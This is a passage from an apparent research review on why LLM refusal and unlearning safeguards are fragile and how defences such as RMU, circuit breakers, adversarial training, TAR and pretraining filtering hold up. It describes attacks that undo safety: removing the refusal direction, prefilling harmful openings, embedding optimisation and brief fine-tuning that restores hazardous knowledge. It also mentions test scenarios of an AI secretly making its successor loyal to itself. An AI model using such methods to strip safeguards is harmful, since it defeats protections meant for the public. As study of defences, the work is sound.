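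Guo and colleagues also patched activations between the model before and after benign training. Replacing the fine-tuned model's activation after the final layer with the earlier model's restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words over compliance words. But that activation almost completely determines the scores for the first word, so every explanation predicts this result, and it does not show that the final layer caused the change.

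The speed of recovery is better evidence. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, training on ten safety examples returned the rate of harmful answers to zero. Starting the response with the opening words of a refusal, with no further training, lowered the rate from 60% to 2% in the Llama model with the most safety training. The model had evidently kept much of what it needed to refuse. But Guo and colleagues did not report how often the repaired models refused harmless requests, so the ten examples may have partly taught the models to refuse more in general.

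Their claim that safety is much more fragile than general ability is better supported in Qwen than in Llama. After training on the same 100 examples, the Llama models lost a substantial 14 to 16 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The Qwen models lost only 3 to 5 points but still gave harmful answers to 64% to 72% of requests.

The researchers also tested a rival explanation, gradient conflict, which holds that benign examples undo refusal when they push the weights in much the same direction as harmful ones. They used two published methods to select the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. The table shows the rate of harmful answers after training Llama on these or on 100 random examples.

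| Safety training added to Llama | Random examples | Low conflict, similarity method | Low conflict, outlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| About 10,000 examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Guo and colleagues write that high-conflict, low-conflict and random examples did comparable damage, but they give no figures for the high-conflict ones. Low-conflict examples did less damage than random ones in five of six comparisons, so conflict seems to affect how severe the damage is. But conflict can't be necessary for the damage unless both methods miss the conflict that matters. That is possible, because DataShield selected benign examples by a different score, and its lowest-scoring ones left models safer than before.

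### Whether refusal can be both flat and sharp

Springer and colleagues' explanation requires high curvature in safety-sensitive directions, whereas Guo and colleagues found that safety training makes the model flatter. These claims can both be true if the first is about how curvature is distributed and the second is about how much there is, since a model can have little curvature overall and still have most of it in a few directions. Before the additional safety training, Guo and colleagues found that the strongest direction in each block of weights accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for refusals, compared with 27% for science answers. They did not report this share after the additional training.

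If damage to safety grows with the fourth power of time, reducing curvature would not protect a model for long. Even if it cut the damage a hundredfold at every point in time, a given amount of damage would take only about 3.2 times as long to appear (⁴√100 ≈ 3.2).

The two accounts still disagree about when sharpness matters. Springer and colleagues calculate the damage from the curvature before fine-tuning and treat later changes in curvature as a minor correction. An 11-fold increase over 100 training examples is too large to treat that way. If the increase is real and not a by-product of refusals becoming less likely, the initial curvature alone cannot predict the damage.

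### The pull of pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, attribute fragility to the amount of data used in each stage of training. They treat a language model as a compression program, since a model that predicts text well can also compress it well. In their theorem, a model learns from a large dataset, a small one and a still smaller third one that acts as a disturbance. As the third dataset grows, the model's fit to each of the other two changes at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If there were 100,000 times as much pretraining data as safety data, the fit to the safety data would change about 100,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues call this elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

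The theorem simplifies language to binary tokens and assumes that the datasets are separate and that their probabilities follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few sequences are very common. It also models the three datasets as one combined dataset, but real models learn from them in order, and recent data can have influence far out of proportion to its size. This makes the theorem a weak basis for predicting what the latest round of training will do.

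Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. The first, resistance, is that returning towards the base model is easier than moving away from it. They saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning, then trained earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones and later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes barely, as with 0.1719 and 0.1721. However, the earlier checkpoints may just have written more predictable answers, which would also lower the loss.

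The other prediction, rebound, is that a model with more safety training loses its effects faster. The researchers trained Llama-2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safety training started out safer but deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. The initial decline was also faster in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) has since extended the elasticity framework to individual training examples.

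Fine-tuning on unsafe examples is a poor test of whether a model returns to its pretrained behaviour, because the examples teach unsafe behaviour whatever the model learned before. Benign data is more informative, and Guo and colleagues fine-tuned two model families on 100 benign examples from Alpaca or Dolly. In all four combinations, the version trained on about 10,000 safety examples gave fewer harmful answers afterwards than the version trained on 256. The rebound hypothesis predicts that the version with more safety training would give more harmful answers. But the version trained on 256 examples also did worse than the original Instruct model every time, so refusal does not become steadily more durable with more safety training.

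### Traces of earlier harmful training

Two models can refuse equally often and still differ in how easily they lose that behaviour. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of the Qwen1.5 base model at each of three sizes. One version received 1,000 safety examples, and the other received 1,000 harmful examples followed by the same safety training. Both versions then gave almost no harmful answers on HarmBench. When the researchers trained both on the same new harmful examples, safety deteriorated faster at first in the version that had already been trained on harmful examples, at all three sizes.

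They also checked whether the models already differed before this retraining. Their probe translates a network's activations into the 20 words most strongly associated with them, and a language model counts the words that name a relevant harmful goal or method. For one request that the model refused, the list included "phishing". Lists from previously exposed models generally contained more such words, especially in the middle and later layers. The largest average gap, in the 4B model, was 0.106 words per list, or about one extra word in every nine or ten lists.

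This small gap depends heavily on the translation method. When the researchers applied the model's output layer directly to the activations in one training run per size, the gap was −0.006, 0.052 and 0.035 words, versus 0.111, 0.121 and 0.100 with their own method. The probe also read each model's activations during its own answer, so differences in how the models worded their refusals could contribute to the gap.

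The faster deterioration is stronger evidence that earlier training has a lasting effect, but its cause is less clear. In the main comparison, the exposed models had also received twice as much fine-tuning. Elasticity could explain the result if the earlier harmful examples add to the pull away from safety. Routing could also explain it if safety training suppresses a pathway to harmful answers without removing it.

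### Predictions that would separate the explanations

Each explanation implies a different result for a model that has lost refusal through benign fine-tuning, or is about to:

| Explanation | Experiment | Result it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Few weights | After fine-tuning, return only the selected safety weights to their original values | Refusal largely returns |
| Curvature | Choose data whose first gradient avoids the sensitive directions, then measure the safety cost at each early step | The cost grows about 16-fold whenever training time doubles |
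| Routing | Return only the late MLPs to their original weights | Refusal returns, while restoring earlier layers has much less effect |
| Elasticity | Compare the model's answer probabilities with those of its base model throughout fine-tuning | They move towards the base model's, and move faster after more pretraining |

The curvature explanation also predicts that removing the sensitive part of the update only once, at the start, will fail, and that recalculating the sensitive directions and removing that part at every step will work much better. The few-weights and routing explanations would be hard to tell apart if most of the selected weights were in the late MLPs, so the first experiment would need to restore the selected weights inside and outside those layers separately.

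Freezing the late MLPs during harmful training would also test the routing explanation, but the result would be ambiguous if refusal still broke. Freezing the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B during such training only moved the break in refusal to later layers, and freezing the late ones might likewise move it to earlier layers.

A test of elasticity should use benign data that resembles neither the pretraining text nor harmful answers. Otherwise, a model could move towards its base version just by learning the new examples. The models being compared should also have the same fine-tuning history, because the *DANGERLENS* experiments found that two models with equal refusal rates can differ in how easy they are to change.

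## Unlearning and adversarial training: whether they reach deeper

If a few dozen training steps can make a chat model answer harmful requests, the knowledge it needs to answer them must still be in its weights. Some researchers have therefore tried to remove that knowledge or make it unusable. Others still rely on refusal, but train the model to refuse under conditions that would normally make it comply.

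We can test these methods against three kinds of attack: prompts, where the attacker controls only the text; edits to the model's activations while it runs; and retraining, which changes the weights. A method can withstand one kind and fail against the others. Editing activations requires access to the model's internals, so the last two kinds matter most for models that anyone can download.

### Misdirecting activations

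Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, published 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge that is close to hazardous knowledge without being dangerous to publish. The same project produced an unlearning method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which trains a few of the lower layers to minimise

L = mean |h(t) − c·u|² over hazardous text + α · mean |h(t) − h₀(t)|² over ordinary text

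Here h(t) is the activation at token t in the model being trained, h₀(t) is the activation in the original model, u is a fixed random direction and c scales it. The first term pushes activations for all hazardous text towards the same meaningless vector. The second keeps activations for other text close to their original values.

An early version, called CUT, pushed activations in a more meaningful direction, the difference between the model's activations when told it was a novice in a subject and when told it was an expert. In Zephyr-7B, CUT lowered accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would score 25%, while accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Linear probes recovered the hazardous answers only slightly more often than chance, which Li and colleagues took as evidence that CUT did more than hide the information.

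CUT was less precise than these averages suggest, because accuracy on introductory virology and computer security also fell sharply. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) similarly criticizes RMU and related methods for disturbing activations without regard to the features they contain, and proposes a more selective version.

### Whether the knowledge is gone

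Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested RMU against all three standards. They compared it with a Zephyr model that they had trained by DPO to refuse questions on the same subjects, and with negative preference optimisation (NPO). NPO keeps only the rejected half of the DPO loss:

−(2/β) log σ( −β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] )

where y is a hazardous answer. The loss falls as that answer becomes less likely than it was in the original model π₀. Like the unlearning loss that Jain and colleagues used on their artificial language, it needs a second term to preserve ordinary answers.

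The table shows accuracy on the biosecurity questions. The original model scored 64.4%.

| Test | RMU | NPO | DPO refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Answers read from the best single layer | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Optimised prompt | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Directions removed from activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Retraining on ten harmless examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

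RMU was best at preventing the recovery of knowledge when the researchers only read the model's activations, and worst when they edited them. Removing one direction at each layer restored all of the model's accuracy without changing the weights, so the information about each question must have survived alongside the noise that RMU added. Reading the activations failed because this noise stops the later layers from computing the answer, which therefore never appears in the activations even though the weights can still produce it. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost knowledge.

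Fine-tuning on ten harmless examples restored about 92% of the accuracy that RMU had removed, compared with 80% for refusal training and 66% for NPO. With 1,000 examples, all three models recovered completely. NPO was the most resistant, but it also lowered the MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%, so general damage to the model may explain some of its resistance.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave a stricter definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could guess from other knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let U(θ) be the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the fact only if

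I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, the final weights would have been no different, apart from chance, if the true answer had been the other year.

Nobody can calculate how much information about unlearned facts remains in a large model's weights, so Deeb and Roger designed an approximate test. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of independent facts, retrained it on four fifths of them, and asked it about the rest. Retraining on some of the facts can't teach the model the others, so any knowledge of the others must have remained in the weights.

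The three methods tested were RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which raises the loss on unwanted facts while lowering it on other text. They mostly hid facts from pretraining instead of removing them. After retraining, the models reached at least 88% of the accuracy of an original model given the same retraining. That figure slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing alone scores 25%. If the original model scored 60%, for example, 88% of that would be 53%, which is still about four fifths of the original margin over guessing.

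The results were different for invented birthdays that the model had learned through fine-tuning. Recovery was still high for RMU, but below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. These last two methods may have removed nearly everything, since a model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining. Fine-tuned facts seem much easier to erase than pretrained ones, although this comparison rests on a single fine-tuned dataset. Tests that add facts by fine-tuning and then remove them can therefore make an unlearning method look better than it is.

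Deeb and Roger also checked that their test could detect knowledge they knew was still in the model. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the others to 83%. A method that hid each fact in a different way might still pass the test without removing anything.

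### Rerouting harmful answers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, adapted RMU's approach to harmful answers in general. Their method, representation rerouting, minimises

L = a · max(0, cos(h, h₀)) over harmful text + b · |h − h₀| over ordinary text

The first term is zero once the new activation h is perpendicular to the original activation h₀, so h can move in any direction that makes them perpendicular. During training, a falls to half its initial value while b rises from zero to that same value.

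The harmful examples are mostly answers without the requests that led to them, so the model learns to react to harmful content as it writes it, however the user obtained it. The ordinary examples include refusals, which preserves the existing refusal mechanism. The method trains only a LoRA adapter, so the original weights and everything they encode remain unchanged.

In Llama 3 8B, rerouting reduced the average success rate of various attacks from 38.1% to 3.8%, with almost no loss of conversational ability. When an answer already began with harmful text, the rate fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. In one such case, the activations diverged from their original directions from layer 10 onwards but not at layer 5, as expected, since the researchers applied the loss at layers 10 and 20. The safeguard thus still works well after the first words of an answer, when ordinary refusal training is weakest.

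A comparison with probes suggests that the unmodified model already represented most of this text as harmful. Zou and colleagues trained classifiers on its activations and stopped any answer they flagged. Across five tests, attacks succeeded on average 32.6% of the time with refusal training alone, 9.0% with a linear probe, 6.8% with a small neural-network probe, and 3.1% with rerouting. Much of the benefit therefore came from acting on a signal already present in the model's activations. However, the attacks did not try to evade the probes, so the test was easier for the probes.

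Circuit breakers did worse under stronger tests. Zou and colleagues had reported a success rate of 9.6% for attacks that optimise the vectors representing the input tokens. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, raised this to 100% with a few changes to the attack. Such attacks require access to the model's internals, so this result is weak evidence about ordinary prompts. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested five kinds of fine-tuning. On average, harmful requests then succeeded 84.8% of the time against circuit breakers and 72.5% against the ordinary Llama 3 chat model.

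### Training against disturbed activations

Adversarial training looks for inputs that make a model fail and trains the model to behave well on them. Latent adversarial training searches for changes to the activations instead. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a targeted version with two alternating steps:

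1. Find the disturbance δ, no longer than ε, that minimises L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ).
2. Change the weights to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), y).

Here f is the part of the network before the disturbance, g is the part after it, ỹ is a harmful answer and y is a refusal. The first step finds the small disturbance that makes the harmful answer most likely, and the second trains the model to refuse despite it. Untargeted versions search only for disturbances that make the desired answer less likely.

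During training, the researchers perturbed four layers at the positions of the user's request. They also perturbed the input vectors, so their main Llama 3 result does not isolate the effect of perturbing the layers. Attacks that began the model's answer with harmful text succeeded 48.8% of the time against the original Llama 3 8B, 13.5% after ordinary refusal training and 6.8% after the combined method. MMLU accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points.

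Latent adversarial training also made unlearning somewhat more durable. After brief retraining on two hazardous examples, models unlearned with this method recovered an average of 59.9% of their lost accuracy, compared with 74.7% for models unlearned without it. Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesised that the method removes the circuits behind harmful behaviour, but wrote that their results did not yet confirm this.

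Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, studied how the untargeted version affects the refusal direction. They compared three forms of Llama-2 7B chat: the original, one trained against disturbances at layer 4, and one trained against disturbances to the input vectors. For each, they took the differences in activation between 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and measured how much of the variation in these differences lay along the main directions. They then removed each model's own refusal direction and gave it 520 harmful requests.

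| Model | First direction | Second direction | Refusals after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 49.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 54% | 20% | 16.9% |
| Input-vector adversarial training | 43.8% | 4.8% | 38.1% |

Refusal became more concentrated, although Abbas and colleagues had expected the disturbances to spread it over more directions. The difference between 16.9% and 20.4% is small enough to be chance, but latent adversarial training clearly gave no protection against this edit. Training on the input vectors gave some.

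The order of the models fits Labunets's account of why refusal is easy to remove. Calculated from the first direction's share, the stable rank is about 1.9 for latent adversarial training, 2.0 for the original and 2.3 for input-vector training. The model with the highest stable rank kept the most refusals. But three models are too few to establish a trend, and the differences also reflect the topic and style of the prompts.

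### Training without the refusal direction

A more direct way to protect refusal is to remove the refusal direction during training. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, did this with the loss

L = −p log π(refusal | x, direction removed) − (1 − p) log π(refusal | x) − log π(answer | x′)

where x is a harmful request, x′ is a harmless one and p is how often training removes the direction. The direction can shift as the weights change, so the researchers recalculated it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. This needs no search for a worst-case disturbance and costs about a tenth as much as latent adversarial training.

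The method was based on evidence that many kinds of attack weaken the refusal direction. Successful attacks shifted activations in roughly the opposite direction, and restoring the refusal direction to its usual strength for harmful requests made the attacks fail. The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because strengthening this direction would probably have caused refusals regardless of how the attacks worked.

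The next table shows how often harmful requests succeeded when the researchers removed the refusal direction from the finished models.

| Added training | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 85.6% | 92.8% |
| Ordinary refusals | 50.8% | 70.0% | 44.2% |
| Input-vector adversarial training | 36.5% | 67.2% | 64.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 45.0% | – | – |
| Refusal-feature adversarial training | 10.4% | 21.1% | 18.8% |

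The method also did well against prompt-based attacks, although latent adversarial training did better against one kind of optimised prompt in Llama 3 (9.1%, compared with 13.3% for the method). When its refusal direction was removed, the trained Llama model sometimes began in a friendly, compliant tone and then declined. It had apparently learned a way of refusing that does not depend on that direction or on the usual opening words.

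The main weakness of this evidence is that the test repeats the edit used in training. Refusal can depend on several directions, and Yu and colleagues removed only one. Some prompts in other languages or in colloquial English still succeeded, perhaps because the requests used to calculate the direction were mostly standard English.

### Training against later fine-tuning

Tamirisa and colleagues extended adversarial training from activations to weights. Their method, tampering attack resistance (TAR), starts with a model that already has a safeguard and runs two nested loops. The inner loop takes a copy of the model and fine-tunes it for up to 64 steps, as someone trying to remove the safeguard might. The outer loop measures how unsafe the copy has become and changes the original weights to reduce that:

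L = λ₁ · average of L(safety) at attack(θ) + λ₂ · L(ordinary text) at θ

θ denotes the original weights, and attack(θ) denotes the weights after the simulated fine-tuning. The second term preserves predictions and activations on ordinary text.

TAR treats the change made by the inner loop as fixed, whereas an exact gradient would follow the effect of θ through every inner step. Suppose refusal holds while a single weight b is above zero, and the simulated attack lowers b by 3. If b starts at 1, it ends at −2 and refusal is lost. Raising b from −2 would reduce the safety loss, so the outer loop raises the starting value until it exceeds 3. An attack that lowers b by 6 would still succeed. Real networks are far more complicated, but the example shows why protection may not extend to kinds of fine-tuning that the inner loop never simulated.

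The choice of safety loss also matters. When Tamirisa and colleagues set the outer loop to maximise the attacker's prediction error, the error rose sharply in the first few inner steps and then fell again. For hazardous knowledge, they therefore trained the copy to spread its probability evenly over possible next tokens, which kept the error high throughout the inner loop. For refusal, they used the DPO loss.

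They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B models in as many as 26 ways, most for 500 steps. The table shows the models' average accuracy on hazardous questions afterwards.

| Subject | No safeguard | RMU | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% |

This was a large improvement, but accuracy on other subjects fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points. The averages can also hide failures. If 20 of the 26 attacks left the model at chance accuracy and six restored all its biosecurity knowledge, the average would still be about 35%. Resistance varied for methods that train only a small number of parameters, such as LoRA, and for some learning rates outside those used in training.

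TAR helped much less with refusal. After fine-tuning, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary chat model, and the model's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. The knowledge results therefore do not show that TAR can make refusal durable.

### Where the methods stand in 2026

Later evaluations question both how well these methods work and how researchers test them. *TamperBench* (2026) applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models because earlier studies differed in their attacks, assumptions and measures. *K-Bench* (2026) criticises weight-based unlearning for assuming that answers to test questions reveal all the remaining knowledge. It adds that methods applied while a model runs may suppress an answer but leave the underlying representation intact.

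The ratings below come from the separate studies described above, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Method | Resists prompts | Resists activation edits | Resists retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Poorly | No | No |
| NPO | Partly | Partly | Briefly |
| Circuit breakers | Mostly | Some edits | No |
| Latent adversarial training | Mostly | Slightly | Slightly, when added to unlearning |
| Refusal-feature adversarial training | Mostly | Mostly, for one direction | Not tested |
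| TAR, hazardous knowledge | Not a goal | Not tested | Mostly, with exceptions |
| TAR, refusal | Not a goal | Not tested | Slightly |

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) examines whether safeguards against fine-tuning also withstand methods that involve no training, namely removing the refusal direction and supplying the start of an answer. It reports that current safeguards make a model safer initially but leave harmful knowledge from pretraining in place, so these simpler methods can still elicit it.

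The same study removes the refusal direction during safety training and combines this with existing safeguards. The combination made both direction-removal and fine-tuning attacks less successful. Training a model to refuse without its usual refusal direction has therefore remained useful since 2024, and it may also help against retraining, which Yu and colleagues did not test. Filtering harmful material out of the pretraining data avoids having to remove the knowledge later, but it requires training the model again from the start.

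## Safety in pretraining data and broader value training

Fine-tuning cannot restore knowledge that a model never had. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how durable this safeguard is by pretraining models on data without the hazardous biology that unlearning methods try to remove afterwards. Other researchers have changed pretraining data to influence how a model behaves rather than what it knows. Both approaches might affect a model more deeply than ordinary refusal training, because they act while its representations are still forming.

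### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* filtered pretraining documents in two stages. First, a text search flagged any document that contained at least two technical terms from a list, which a language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on hazardous biology. The search flagged about 8% of the pretraining documents. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents and clear the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

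O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For the first 500 billion, they filtered the data for both kinds of filtered model with the word list alone, removing every flagged document. For the last 50 billion, they did the same for the stricter version but used the classifier for the milder one, which reduced the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5.0%.

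The researchers tested the models' knowledge with WMDP biosecurity questions. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full set, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the rest, the unfiltered model scored 43.6% and the mildly filtered one 33.9%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filtered model kept nearly half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. But the filtered models did no better than chance when they had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, so much of the remaining margin may come from clues in the options. Filtering lowered the MMLU score by only one point.

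The researchers then fine-tuned the models on hazardous biology for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models still had little of the knowledge, whereas earlier defences had mostly failed within a few hundred steps. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles restored none of it, although the same training quickly undid circuit breakers. This fits Deeb and Roger's definition of removal. If a fact appears only in the discarded documents, the weights cannot depend on it, so training on harmless text cannot restore it as it can a fact that is only hidden.

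In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps could cheaply run thousands more. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good training data, since the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information it is given. Filtered models did well on 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breakers largely prevented this, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract.

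Anthropic's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) studies an alternative to deletion. The method confines dual-use knowledge, which has both harmless and harmful applications, to modules of the network that a developer can switch on or off.

### Why filtering does less for refusal

Filtering pretraining data may have contributed to the refusals of some base models, but it seems a poor way to make refusal durable. O'Brien and colleagues tested this on two instruction-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter models from *Safety Pretraining*, one pretrained on ordinary web text and the other on text without toxic and harmful material. The filtered model resisted harmful fine-tuning only slightly better than the other, and it was much more likely to comply when the prompt contained examples of harmful requests with compliant answers.

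To explain the difference, O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge from propensity. Knowledge of a laboratory technique is precise and comes from a few documents, so removing those documents leaves a gap in what the model knows. A propensity, such as trying to comply with a harmful request, needs no precise information, and a model can learn it from almost any text in which somebody answers a question. They offer this as a hypothesis and tested it on small models.

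The toxicity probes in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* suggest that a model needs examples of harm to recognise it. If so, filtering can even weaken refusal. *Safety Pretraining* therefore rewrites most harmful text instead of discarding it. A classifier gives every document a harm score from 0 to 5. A language model rewrites moderately harmful documents (scores 1 to 3) to explain the risks and the context. For example, it turned the caption of a lynching postcard into a conversation between a parent and a child about racism. The researchers turned the worst documents into dialogues in which an assistant refuses, then rewrote those dialogues as articles with a moral lesson.

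The researchers trained several models on different mixtures of this data and gave them all the same kind of safety fine-tuning. After that, harmful requests almost never succeeded. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the GSM8K math problems and tested them again.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
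| Rewritten documents added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues also added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons also added | 20.0% |

A further measure lowered the rate to about 8%. During pretraining, the researchers inserted a special tag at random points in harmful passages. When the finished model writes an answer, a search procedure can discard the continuations most likely to lead to the tag. When the researchers introduced the tag only during instruction tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded. They conclude that the model has to learn the association between the tag and harmful text in pretraining. But the model tagged during pretraining was also trained on far more tagged text, so the difference could be due to timing, quantity or both. Anyone who downloads the model can bypass this protection by running it without the search procedure.

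### Pretraining on text about well-behaved AI

A base model asked to continue a text about an AI assistant has to predict what such an assistant would do. It can learn this from science fiction, news and research on dangerous AI as well as from conversations. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing this material changes the model's choices. They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. One was trained on ordinary data and another on ordinary data with most text about AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary data plus synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the total. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

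The test has 4,174 scenarios, each with a good and a bad action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The researchers wrote synthetic documents to match about two thirds of the scenarios and held out the rest. The table shows how often the base models chose the bad action.

| Pretraining data | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
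|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones, and the benefit extended to scenarios without matching documents. It is less certain that ordinary text does harm, because random choices would be bad 50% of the time, and the 45% rate for the model trained on ordinary text could reflect weak preferences as much as bad ones. Adding bad examples raised the rate slightly, and only in the scenarios they matched.

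All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model pretrained on good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model pretrained on examples of badly behaved AI now also did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because post-training can more easily correct a behaviour the model already represents clearly. Models trained on the good examples averaged 2 to 4 points lower across seven capability tests.

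The persistence of the effect is consistent with elasticity, but the post-training did little to target the effect. Its safety data mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests, while the scenarios were about deception and power-seeking. The model also only chose between two written options, so the test does not show how it would act over a long task or whether it would refuse a harmful request.

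The good examples also helped when Tice and colleagues added them only in a final stage of one billion tokens, half of which were synthetic. After post-training, the resulting model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on good examples throughout.

### The last stretch of pretraining

*Similar Models Learn Differently* tests how a similar change affects refusal itself. The researchers made six copies of OLMo 2 1B after 49 billion tokens of pretraining and trained each on a further 500 million tokens from a different source: general web text, filtered web text, discussions of norms for AI, safety text, mathematics or synthetic educational material. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. Every copy then received the same supervised fine-tuning, which included refusals, and the same DPO on preference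 data about general helpfulness.

After supervised fine-tuning, the two versions refused harmful requests at almost the same rate, 88.2% for the safety version and 89.5% for the web version. DPO then reduced refusal by 24.0 percentage points in the safety version and 32.2 in the web version. Reinforcement learning on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers had a similar effect. Both versions learned the task equally well, but refusal fell by 6.1 points in the safety version and 16.9 in the web version.

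The text on AI norms contained more explicit refusals than the safety text but gave no consistent protection, so training on the wording of refusals cannot fully explain the safety text's effect. The order of the data also mattered. The researchers trained two further copies on both safety text and filtered web text, in opposite orders. The table shows the drop in each version's refusal rate during DPO, in percentage points, for three sets of harmful requests.

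| Last data before fine-tuning | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web text | 11.7 | 33.0 | 51.9 |
| Safety text | 8.4 | 27.8 | 35.7 |
| Safety text, then filtered web text | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 |
| Filtered web text, then safety text | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 |

Another 500 million tokens of web text cancelled the benefit. This is hard to reconcile with the safety text having permanently reshaped the model's representations. The benefit also shrank when the same amount of safety text came later in pretraining. In one set of comparisons, it was 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens, 3.0 after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. Given the variation between runs, the 3.0-point benefit is not clearly different from zero.

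Tice and colleagues found a large effect with about the same proportion of late data, but most of their test scenarios closely matched the synthetic documents. They also measured the model's choices directly, rather than how well a behaviour learned in fine-tuning survived the next stage.

The safety version also refused more harmless requests that only sounded dangerous. Its average score on four capability tests was 0.9 points lower, a gap that existed before DPO. A harm classifier found little difference between the two versions' answers. The safety text seems to have preserved a general tendency to refuse more than an ability to pick out harmful requests.

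### Variation between training runs

Most of these comparisons use one pretraining run for each kind of data, because pretraining is expensive. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much a result can depend on the run. They used 75 base models with one billion parameters each, three for each of 25 pretraining datasets. They gave every model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models. They collected 20 answers from each of these models to each of 3,212 harmful requests that used a technique to avoid refusal.

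For each model, they calculated how often it failed to refuse each prompt, and then correlated these rates between pairs of models, after correcting for noise from the small number of answers:

| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Two versions of one base model therefore fail on nearly the same prompts, while a model from a second run on the same data has noticeably different weaknesses. Even repeating a run with the same initial weights and data order raised the correlation only to 0.844, because small numerical differences between computations on graphics processors accumulate during training. The most effective attack template was the same for both models in 67% of pairs from the same base model, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data.

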